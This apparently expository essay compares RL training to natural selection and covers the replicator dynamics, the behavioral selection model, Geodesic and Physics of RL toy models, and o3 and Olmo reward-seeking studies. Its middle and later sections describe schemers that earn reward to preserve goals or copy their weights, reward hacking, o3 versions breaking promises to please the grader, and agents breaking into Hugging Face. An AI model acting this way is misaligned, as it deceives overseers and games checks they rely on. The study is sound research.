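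Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a coin game in which the learner tries to match an opponent's choice. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the learner has almost stopped playing tails, so the ordinary gradient is slow to bring tails back. The researchers then added a useless action that always loses the round. The ordinary gradient's shortfall against the best single action then grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of a method equivalent to the replicator equation stayed constant. A neural-network version of that method also learned faster than the ordinary gradient in two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel.

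The extra *p* also matters when two habits earn the same reward. Under the replicator equation, their ratio stays constant. Under the ordinary gradient, the habit that starts out more common pulls further ahead for as long as worse options remain, as Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. For example, if one habit appears in 20% of attempts and another in 10%, and both earn 0.9 while everything else earns 0.6, the more common habit's score rises twice as fast. The habits that training favours therefore depend on the model's starting tendencies as well as on what succeeds.

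These results come from simplified cases. The exact match proved by Hennes and colleagues requires a single situation, a separate score for every action, and an update that takes every action into account. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) extends the connection to a continuous-time version of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but the match is exact only if the algorithm's estimates of each action's value are correct. A language model is much further from these conditions because the same weights produce its behaviour in every situation. The replicator equation gives a reasonable first guess about which habits will spread in such a model, but not their exact shares.

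### Mutation and gradient descent

A separate line of work compares random mutation of a network's weights with gradient descent. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple evolutionary procedure with a single network. At each step, the procedure adds a small random number to each weight. It keeps the change if the error falls or stays the same. If the error rises, it keeps the change with a probability that shrinks as the rise gets larger or, in a stricter version, rejects it.

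Mutations that reduce the error survive more often, so the average accepted step points downhill. Whitelam and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small mutations, this procedure amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. The average over many runs follows ordinary gradient descent or, in the stricter version of the procedure, a form of gradient descent whose step length does not depend on the steepness of the slope.

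The researchers checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. In a network with 7,489 weights and eight hidden layers, the average of 100 runs produced essentially the same weights as gradient descent. The two no longer match when mutations are large. The result also does not extend to more elaborate schemes, such as those where networks exchange information or mutations change a network's architecture.

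This link between mutation and gradients is real, but it is weaker evidence about animals than it might seem. The procedure has no population, and biological evolution has no obvious counterpart to averaging the weights of a thousand separate runs. The procedure is also far less efficient than gradient descent, which calculates the useful direction instead of taking mostly random steps. According to the formulas for the stricter version, the useful part of a typical step in the larger network is about 1/150 as long as the random part. With a billion weights, it would be about 1/56,000 as long.

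Frank reaches gradient descent from the Price equation instead. The covariance between fitness and a trait equals the variance of the trait times the slope of fitness, meaning how steeply fitness rises with the trait. For the habit of checking, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the slope is 1.429 − 0.952 = 0.476, which again gives 0.043. As the variants cluster more and more tightly around their average, this slope turns into the gradient. Frank generalises the result to what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

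Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Δ*θ* is the change in the parameters, which can be an animal population's average traits or a network's weights. The force, *f*, is the slope of performance. The metric, *M*, scales the effect of the force in each direction. The bias, *b*, covers influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is random noise. In natural selection, *M* consists of the variances and covariances of traits in the population. In plain gradient descent, *M* is the step size, which is the same in every direction, and there is no bias or noise.

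Many other methods fit the same scheme. In Bayesian updating, for instance, hypotheses are the variants, their probabilities are the shares, and the likelihood of the data under each hypothesis is its fitness. This somewhat strengthens the case for calling pretraining selection, if we think of it as choosing among hypotheses about text. But gradient descent keeps only one set of weights, so there is no actual population of hypotheses.

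Frank argues that the law covers such single-vector methods because an update depends only on quantities like *M* and *f*, not on how an algorithm obtains them. This is correct as mathematics, but predictions also depend on where *M* comes from. Selection cannot shift a population in a direction in which its members do not vary. Gradient descent can change any weight that affects the error, without needing a suitable variant to appear first. The two processes can therefore produce different traits even though the same formula describes both.

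### Selection of and selection for

Even where training is clearly a form of selection, it may be hard to tell what it selected for. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished between which things are selected and which property they are selected for. He illustrated this with a child's toy, which Luque (2016) describes in *From Toys to Games*. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and has several levels with holes that get narrower further down. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. The toy has selected green balls, but only because they are small.

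In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) defines selection *for* a trait as occurring when having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection *of* a trait occurs when organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. In the toy, there is selection for small size and selection of green.

Luque objects that the toy only filters, whereas natural selection involves reproduction. His alternative is a computer animation in which each blue ball makes two new balls per generation and each red ball makes one. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, although no ball has disappeared. All the balls are the same size, so there is selection for being blue but not for size. Sober's distinction therefore applies to copying as well as to filtering.

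The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a deeper objection. He argued that if two traits always occur together, evolutionary theory cannot determine which one nature selected for, because nature has no intentions and there are no general laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replied that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and causes do not require intentions. Fodor himself accepted that the toy's mechanism determines what it sorts by. Sober seems right that there is a fact about which trait was selected for. But someone who sees only the pile of green balls at the bottom cannot tell whether the toy sorts by size or color. They would have to look at the holes, or drop in a small red ball.

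The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows the same thing in a language model. The team fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B. "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

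Training selected for correct answers on label A. The name Alice and the refusals on label B came along with them, like the green colour, though nobody had rewarded either. Someone looking only at the training scores would have seen only improvement. In a variant, the characters differed in which years' questions they would answer. Training on questions marked 2025 and then 2026 improved performance on each year in turn, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero. The researchers built these bundles of habits on purpose, and say that natural cases may not look much like them. The experiments show that such failures can happen, but not how often.

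The problem is worse for inner traits, because most graders evaluate only a model's output. Imagine one model that tries to give true answers and another that tries to give whatever answers the grader will mark as correct. If the grader makes no mistakes in training, the two behave identically and get the same reward. Training then selects for correct answers and also selects whichever inner process happened to produce them, so developers cannot tell from a perfect score which model they have.

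### By-products

Some traits have no use when they first appear. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, begin with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. An architect cannot put a dome on arches without creating these spaces. Artists filled each of the four spandrels under the dome with an evangelist and a river, so skilfully that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

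Gould and Lewontin regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, but they complained that biologists tended to split an animal into separate traits and invent a use for each. A tyrannosaur probably used its tiny front legs for something, but that use does not explain why they became so small. They may have shrunk as a side effect of growth changes that enlarged the head and hind legs.

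One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model, and to a lesser extent their own mates, much more on the first occasion than later. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the model from the first time, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When another team repeated the experiment with a related species, males never attacked their mates after seeing the model. That team still devised an explanation in which both results were adaptive.

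The same temptation exists with trained systems. A chatbot that apologises a lot may do so because graders preferred apologies, because it picked up the habit from human text, or because graders rewarded politeness in general and apologies were a by-product. All three explanations are plausible and consistent with the chatbot having done well in training. Developers would have to test them against each other, which Barash did not do, for example by training copies of the same base model with a grader that rewards politeness but ignores apologies.

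## Which traits does training favour across many situations?

Training on varied tasks should favour habits that help with many of them, such as planning ahead or checking one's work, because these habits earn reward more often. Researchers have paid most attention to reward-seeking, a less welcome habit that could also be useful almost everywhere in training. It means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on it, whether or not the result is what the designers wanted. People do something similar when they study for the exam and neglect the subject.

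### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model, a framework from December 2025, describes an AI system as a collection of patterns whose influence on its actions can grow or shrink. A pattern is any computation inside the system that affects what it does, and it may be active only in certain contexts. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach out whenever its camera shows rubbish near the centre. A pattern has a lot of influence if, in many situations, the system would act very differently without it. It gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay that puts the model into equations, calls the model the simplest hypothesis about why reinforcement learning would produce any particular way of reasoning.

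Some of these patterns are motivations. In this framework, a motivation for X makes the system choose actions that it expects to lead to X. It need not involve feelings or a long-term plan. Even a tendency to close every bracket in a computer program counts as a motivation. Thinking in terms of motivations makes prediction easier because one can ask whether training would strengthen a system that was good at getting X, instead of listing everything the system might do.

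The framework uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Its main example is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and the score it gets from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. The reward is the sum of these two results. A higher reward gives the patterns behind the actions more influence over the agent after deployment. That influence has further effects, such as power over what happens in the world.

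Whether training favours a motivation can depend on what the agent can do. Suppose a coding agent wants a high number in the log file where a computer records its rewards. If it edits the file, the reward used in training stays the same, so training doesn't strengthen the motivation. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass more tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward used in training, so training strengthens the motivation even though it has nothing to do with good code.

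The motivation that developers intend may not be the one that training favours most. Suppose an agent's code is run on ten tests worth one point each, and a reward model adds up to five more points. One of the tests is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. An agent that just wants to write correct code passes the other nine tests and might get four points from the reward model, for a total of 13. An agent that also passes the faulty test and does whatever the reward model scores highly can get 15.

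### Reward-seekers, schemers and patchworks

At least three kinds of motivation could earn all 15 points. A reward-seeker pursues the reward itself, while an influence-seeker pursues whatever will make training strengthen it. The two usually act alike, but developers can tell them apart by openly offering a high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker accepts even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency away, whereas the influence-seeker refuses because accepting would reduce its influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls both of them fitness-seekers. It argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, and that the same is true of several related goals.

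A schemer has a goal that later influence would help it achieve. The stock example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It can't make many paperclips during training, so it earns reward to reach deployment with its goal intact. Almost any long-term goal would give it the same reason to earn reward. Schemers can still lose out in training. For example, one might mistake a test for a real opportunity to copy its own weights out of the company, and get caught.

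The remaining possibility is a patchwork of narrow habits. One habit satisfies faulty tests when there are any, another produces comments that the reward model scores highly, and none of them has to be about reward or the future. The right mix of habits scores as well as a reward-seeker. The patchwork's behaviour after training is the hardest to predict, because it depends on which habits make it up. It could go on acting much as it did in training.

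New situations make a patchwork of separate habits less likely. An agent has no habit ready for an unfamiliar kind of task, but it may still work out what the grader will reward. If it succeeds, the update strengthens its general motivation to satisfy the grader. Language models learn general patterns of text for a similar reason, since a pattern that helps with a million sentences is reinforced far more than the memory of one. But developers may use only a few different graders, and then a separate habit for each could be enough.

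Developers also select among whole models. They test a model before releasing it, and may retrain or discard one that behaves badly. This testing catches a reward-seeker that misbehaves when openly offered the chance. It is less likely to catch a schemer or an influence-seeker, which has a reason to behave well during the tests.

### Starting tendencies and early luck

Training does not always produce the motivation that the rewards favour most. The behavioral selection model compares training to Bayesian reasoning, with an AI's starting tendencies as the initial expectation and the rewards as the evidence. If the initial expectation is strong enough, even strong evidence can fail to overturn it.

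Training can only reward behaviour that the model produces. Suppose a model tries a reward hack once in a million attempts. Over 100,000 attempts at tasks where the hack would work, there is a 90% chance that the model never tries it, in which case the high reward it would have earned has no effect on training. Many current models probably finish training without learning some high-reward hacks for this reason. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motivations, since the reward can only strengthen or weaken those that the model has tried out.

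Considerations besides reward might favour one motivation over another. Many different long-term aims lead to scheming, which makes schemers more likely if training picks roughly at random among motivations that fit the training well. Pressure for speed would count against schemers, because a schemer has to reason from its long-term aim, such as making paperclips, to reward before it starts on the task. A reward-seeker can skip that step, and a narrow habit needs hardly any reasoning. A schemer could also turn into a reward-seeker if it did nothing but pursue reward throughout training and its original aim faded from disuse. The framework does not weight these considerations, so it cannot be used to predict which motivation will result.

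Luck early in training matters too. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the more common of two habits with the same reward pulls further ahead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, shows that one habit can pull ahead even when both start out equally common, because training estimates its updates from a limited number of attempts. If two habits each appear in 10% of attempts, there is about a 53% chance that a batch of eight contains one of them and not the other. The habit that appears becomes more likely to appear in the next batch and can end up dominating. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from the same starting point produced very different results, especially with small batches and large updates.

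Training can also reinforce a habit faster than one that gets more reward, if the model already uses the first habit more often. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and also has a hack that always gets full reward. Suppose 10% of attempts are faithful, 1% are hacks, and the rest fail and get no reward. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.09. The ordinary gradient raises the score behind faithful work at a rate of 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.09) = 0.071, and the score behind hacking at a rate of 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.009. The score behind faithful work therefore rises almost eight times as fast, even though hacking gets more reward per attempt.

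This advantage doesn't last. Once 99% of attempts are faithful and 1% are hacks, the average reward is 0.802. Faithful attempts now score slightly below average and hacks score well above it, so hacking starts to spread. In this toy model, the habit with the highest reward always takes over eventually, but a real training run may stop before then.

Geodesic applies the same mathematics to motives that produce identical behaviour in training. The motive that starts out more common tends to take over. The simulated runs looked the same throughout training, whatever the initial mixture of motives, but only those that began with mostly good motives still behaved well in new situations. A schemer that sometimes misbehaves during training receives slightly less reward, so an honest motive that starts out rare might still overtake it. Geodesic's researchers say their models do not prove that the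 same effects occur in language models, and the models cover only one task at a time.

### Why varied training may favour general habits

*Physics of RL* deals with many tasks at once. It divides a system's attempts into reward-seeking ones, in which the system reasons about the reward, and ones that rely on local skill, a way of doing the particular task without thinking about reward. The share of reward-seeking attempts in each environment, or kind of task, changes much as a variant's share does under the replicator equation. But the fitness of both approaches also changes, because the system gets better at whatever it practises.

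The outcome depends on three quantities. The skill gap is how much more reward the reward-seeking attempts earn than the others. Learnability is how quickly a skill or tendency grows with practice. Transfer is how much of that growth carries over to other environments. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes the framework in terms of motivations, where a well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful, strengthens the motivation behind it and weakens the others.

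When a model is trained in a single environment, reward-seeking can become dominant because it scores higher at the start, before skills specific to that environment can match it. It can also start with the same score and become dominant by improving much faster.

Transfer matters more as the number of environments grows. Suppose training in each of 20 environments strengthens a general habit by one unit in that environment and by a tenth of a unit in each of the others. The total effect in each environment is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 units, compared with 1 unit for a purely local habit.

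A difference of this size can decide the outcome. Suppose reward-seeking starts out in 1% of attempts, or odds of 1 to 99. In a single environment, its advantage lasts long enough to multiply those odds by 7.4, which brings it to about 7% of attempts. With 2.9 times the push over the same period, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4^2.9, or about 330, and reward-seeking reaches 77%. This simplified calculation assumes that the extra environments do not help local skill catch up sooner, and it leaves out any improvement in the reward-seeking skill itself.

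The full model predicts how many different environments it takes for reward-seeking to dominate. When there is a skill gap at the start, each tenfold drop in the initial share of reward-seeking multiplies that number by roughly the same factor. The essay also simulates environments that differ in difficulty and in how much they resemble one another. More variety still led to more reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

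These predictions rest on strong assumptions:

- Every attempt either is reward-seeking or is not, and a single number describes the tendency in each environment.
- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- Either approach could eventually earn full reward.
- Getting better at a task directly does not help the attempts that involve reasoning about reward.
- Training covers all the environments in parallel, although the essay reports that a sequence of increasingly hard ones gives a similar picture.

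The model's least realistic assumption is probably that the two skills are separate. A coding agent that seeks reward still needs to know how to code. If improvements in coding also helped the agent when it sought reward, reward-seeking would spread more easily than in the model. However, a commenter on the essay pointed out that reward-seeking might merely rely on local skill. It would then require extra reasoning and add little, so training might not favour it.

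Another commenter observed that arithmetic also generalises well but is not reward-seeking. The model's logic applies to any general habit that increases reward, and the essay itself mentions seeking power as a means to other ends. Whether reward-seeking increases reward depends heavily on the graders. If a program checks a mathematical proof with complete accuracy, thinking about the checker adds little to thinking about the proof, but knowing a grader's quirks can help when it has them.

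The essay proposes testing the model on small systems where researchers can set or measure the skill gap and the transfer. They would first train these systems on single environments to see whether reward-seeking follows the predicted S-shaped curve, then on several at once to see whether reward-seeking needs less of a head start.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

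Adding environments often means adding training too, so isolating the effect of variety requires holding computation fixed. If developers split the same amount of training among 20 environments, each gets a twentieth. In the earlier example, the push on a local habit falls from 1 to 0.05, while the push on a general habit falls from 1 to 0.145. Both habits now grow more slowly in any one environment, but the push on the general habit is 2.9 times as strong. Variety alone could therefore change which trait training favours.

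To measure the pressures on a trait, researchers still need a way to recognise it. A habit such as apologising is easy to recognise, but reward-seeking is much harder, because a system that seeks reward may not state its reasons and may behave exactly as its developers hoped.

### Does reward become the goal?

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target". Reward is a signal that the training procedure uses to change a system's weights, and the procedure can work without the system wanting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was active just before, probably the recognition of rubbish and the movements of the arm. If the robot later learns about the button, its training has given it no particular reason to press the button.

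Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a real case of this kind, in which a game-playing system was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. *Physics of RL* also accepts that a system can earn high reward without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every situation in its training.

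Turner seems right to warn against assuming that reward automatically becomes a goal, but his argument does not rule out reward-seeking as one of the habits that reward strengthens. Unlike the rubbish robot, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about the grader in some attempts, and those attempts score higher, the update will strengthen that reasoning just as it would strengthen checking its work.

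"Wanting reward" describes how a system arrives at its actions, which may be good or bad. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a powerful system, trained with the fitness reward that Silver and Sutton suggest, that might seize control of its own reward signal, force the user into endless exercise, or suggest a sensible routine. The essay's reply was that even the sensible routine could come from a reward-seeker, which might choose it by working out what a good grader would want.

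This also separates reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Reasons about what will earn reward | Does not reason about reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward hacking** | A model makes its code return the answers that the tests expect, after concluding that this will score higher | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |
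| **No reward hacking** | A model considers faking the test results, but decides that a grader would probably notice | A model solves the coding task as intended, with no thought of reward |

The model that decides against faking the results is the hardest to detect, because it behaves exactly as the developers wanted. Meinke argues that such models behave well under supervision and badly when they expect no grader or a flawed one. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular action. On Meinke's account, the agents did it in pursuit of a high score, rather than repeating a trick that had worked before.

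### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what the grader rewards can behave identically in training. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

The researchers used saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents written in the style of pretraining text. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one way of writing code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. The more closely their behaviour followed the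 grader's supposed preference, the higher the model's measured reward-seeking.

The team could have stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a model might not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop, or it might recognise that it was being tested. In one trial where the prompt stated a preference, GPT-5.5 treated the difference between what the grader and the user wanted as a test, and wrote the code the user wanted.

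One set of experiments covered 14 coding evaluations and three style choices, such as double or single quotation marks. Each evaluation used about 1,800 samples per comparison. When the documents set the grader against users or developers, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little or not at all. If later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, their response to the other authorities should have grown as well.

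Another experiment tested honesty. The model made a promise to a supervisor and then had to choose between keeping it and completing its task. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
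|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so telling it that the grader rewarded completion made little difference. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise in most cases. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than it originally had. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general.

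Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and versions of it that had learned to cheat on tests. On average, the original model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, and the cheating versions shifted 86. Training on reward hacking may therefore encourage reward-seeking more broadly, although the two are different.

The o3 results are fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but they come from a single run, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The versions studied were also not the o3 that the public used. Another limit matters for the causal graph. The method cannot distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else, because both would respond to a change in what the grader seems to reward.

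### The attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), a researcher who posts as vigji tried the same kind of experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect found in o3 did not appear. Two days later, Meinke wrote that models were now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The Olmo result suggests that this is not true of every model trained with reinforcement learning, though Meinke may have meant the most advanced models.

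The amount of training is one possible explanation. Olmo 3's later stages took only about nine days, and OpenAI very probably used much more reinforcement learning for o3. If reward-seeking starts out rare, a short run may end before it spreads.

The models may also have differed in how much they could gain by reasoning about their graders. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning relied heavily on answers that a program can check, and when those checks are accurate, a model gains little by reasoning about them. At least some of o3's tasks were different. In one transcript, a version of o3 found a file called grader.py in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. If such opportunities were common in o3's training, reasoning about the grader would often have raised its reward.

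Starting tendencies could matter as well. Olmo 3 went through preference optimisation before reinforcement learning, which may have suppressed some habits. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracked a related trait, how often the model remarks that it is probably being tested. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference optimisation and rose again with reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, which differ only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning does change how Olmo responds to signs of evaluation. This trait is different from trying to please the grader, but a model is unlikely to seek graders' approval if it never notices them.

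The measurement could also explain the difference. The method works only if the documents change the model's beliefs and the model connects those beliefs with its task. A less capable model might learn that "the grader" likes double quotation marks without connecting this to the grading of its own code. It would then look indifferent to the grader whatever its motives were. The rise in o3 could also be specific to OpenAI's run, which outsiders cannot repeat without the intermediate versions.

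Researchers could separate some of these explanations by starting from Olmo 3 and changing one thing at a time. They could train it for longer on the same tasks, give it graders with exploitable flaws, or spread the same amount of training over more kinds of task. If reward-seeking rose only with flawed graders, the skill gap would be the most likely explanation. If it rose with task variety alone, that would support the prediction of Trait Selection Decomposition.

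## Where the human-like traits of trained systems come from

Reward-seeking in a language model resembles a student's habit of studying for the exam, but the resemblance does not reveal how the model got the habit. Training may have strengthened it because it paid, or the model may have absorbed it from things that students wrote. A human-like trait in a trained system can come from at least four sources:

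- Convergence: the system faced a problem that people also face, and arrived at a similar solution independently.
- Imitation: the system learned the trait from human text.
- Human-like graders: people, or models that imitate their judgements, rewarded the trait.
- Chance: random events in training favoured the trait over others that would have done as well.

Knowing where a trait comes from helps predict which systems will have it. If the trait solves a common problem, it should appear in many capable systems that have that problem, but if it was copied from text, a system trained without text should lack it.

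### Telling ancestry from convergence

Biologists face the same question about animals. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same basic set of bones because humans, bats and whales inherited them from a common ancestor. Bats and dragonflies both have wings, but these evolved separately, in response to the same problem of staying in the air. Biologists call the first kind of likeness homology and the second convergence.

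Details that serve no purpose are often the best clue to ancestry. A flipper would work without finger bones, so their presence suggests they were inherited. Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined because swimming fast requires it, so their similar shape is little evidence of how closely they are related.

Language models can inherit human-like traits from the human text they are trained on, much as a species inherits traits from its ancestors. Other systems are trained without human examples, so any human-like traits they have cannot come from imitation. Researchers can compare a model before and after a stage of training, or repeat the training with different random seeds, which biologists can rarely do with a species.

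| Source | Where the trait should appear | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | In systems without human examples, across different designs | A different problem |
| Imitation | In the base model, before any reward | Different text |
| Human-like graders | In later stages of training, growing as they go on | Graders with different preferences |
| Chance | In some runs from a given starting point and not in others | Different random numbers |

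The tests will not always single out one source. For example, a model might learn flattery from text, and graders might then make it far more common.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) studied agents that had nobody to copy. They put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. After that, the hiders got +1 while all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents got no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

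After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to use ramps to jump in. Only 10 million games after that, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

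The hiders' shelter-building and teamwork resemble human behaviour, and partly have a similar origin, since a wall solves the same problem for a person in hiding. The hiders often divided the work by each fetching a box. When defending against box-riding, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

Box-riding, by contrast, has no human counterpart. It worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even while standing on the box they were holding. Training produced both shelter-building and box-riding because both raised the score. Trained systems can be expected to behave like people only to the extent that their environment resembles the human one.

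In the hide-and-seek experiment, the designers set a goal but also supplied objects that made good walls and an action for locking them. When they made the arenas less varied, fewer stages of strategy appeared. The agents' skills were narrower than a person's. Training on hide-and-seek helped only modestly with several separate tests of navigation, memory for objects and construction.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

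Because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, researchers can look for convergence in its network's inner workings. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) searched the network for concepts that human players use. The conventional chess program Stockfish already had formulas for many of these, such as king safety and mobility. The team added 116 more concepts, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

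To look for a concept, the researchers fitted a probe to one layer of the network. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each of the layer's 16,384 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. For concepts with a range of values, the measure of success was

*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

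A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. The team also fitted probes to the raw board, to check that the network was contributing something, and to random targets, to check that a probe could not predict just any target.

Probes began to detect many chess concepts in AlphaZero's network at around 32,000 of a million training steps, when its choice of opening moves was also changing fast. After 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an *r*² above 0.75. Early in training, AlphaZero's own evaluation depended mainly on which side had more valuable pieces, and king safety and mobility became important later. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, so little of this pattern was due to chance.

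A probe can show that a network contains information but not, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, that the network uses it to choose moves. A search for human concepts also cannot find any other kind. As training went on, AlphaZero's assessment of material in the later layers became harder to predict from Stockfish's formula, and its openings did not develop in the order that human play did. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack, extracted some new concepts, and tested whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply them.

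AlphaZero's chess concepts partly resemble those of human players. Any strong player has to protect the king, because losing it loses the game, so it is not surprising that both people and AlphaZero have a concept of king safety. But people also play with limited memory and time, and AlphaZero has no reason to share the concepts they developed because of those limits.

### The dispute over grid cells

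The best-studied claim of convergence between a trained network and a brain concerns grid cells. These are neurons in rats and other mammals that become active whenever the animal is at one of many points in a regular hexagonal pattern, like the centres of honeycomb cells. They help with path integration, or keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements.

Repeating patterns of activity let an animal keep track of its position with fewer cells. In a corridor 60 steps long, an animal with a separate cell for every position would need 60 cells. Three groups of cells whose activity repeats every 3, 4 and 5 steps would take only 12, and because the combination repeats only after 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 steps, it identifies every position in the corridor. Updating is also easy, because a step forward moves the activity in each group on by one cell, wherever the animal is. Real grid cells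 do something similar in two dimensions, in groups called modules.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network to track a simulated rat's position from its speed and direction. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to behave like grid cells, although nobody had built a grid into the network. These units appeared only when the researchers used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the result may be weaker evidence of convergence than it first seemed.

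Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those developed anything like grid cells. Training on the task alone evidently did not guarantee grid cells.

Whether grids appear depends largely on what the network has to output. Many of these models must output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to a single location. Grids tend to appear if the modeller gives each place cell a peak of activity surrounded by a dip, a shape made by subtracting one bell curve from another. This shape makes one spatial scale stand out, and a network that cannot have negative activity represents that scale with hexagons. Plain bell curves fit real place cells better but do not have this effect, so the modellers had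 partly built in the pattern they later found.

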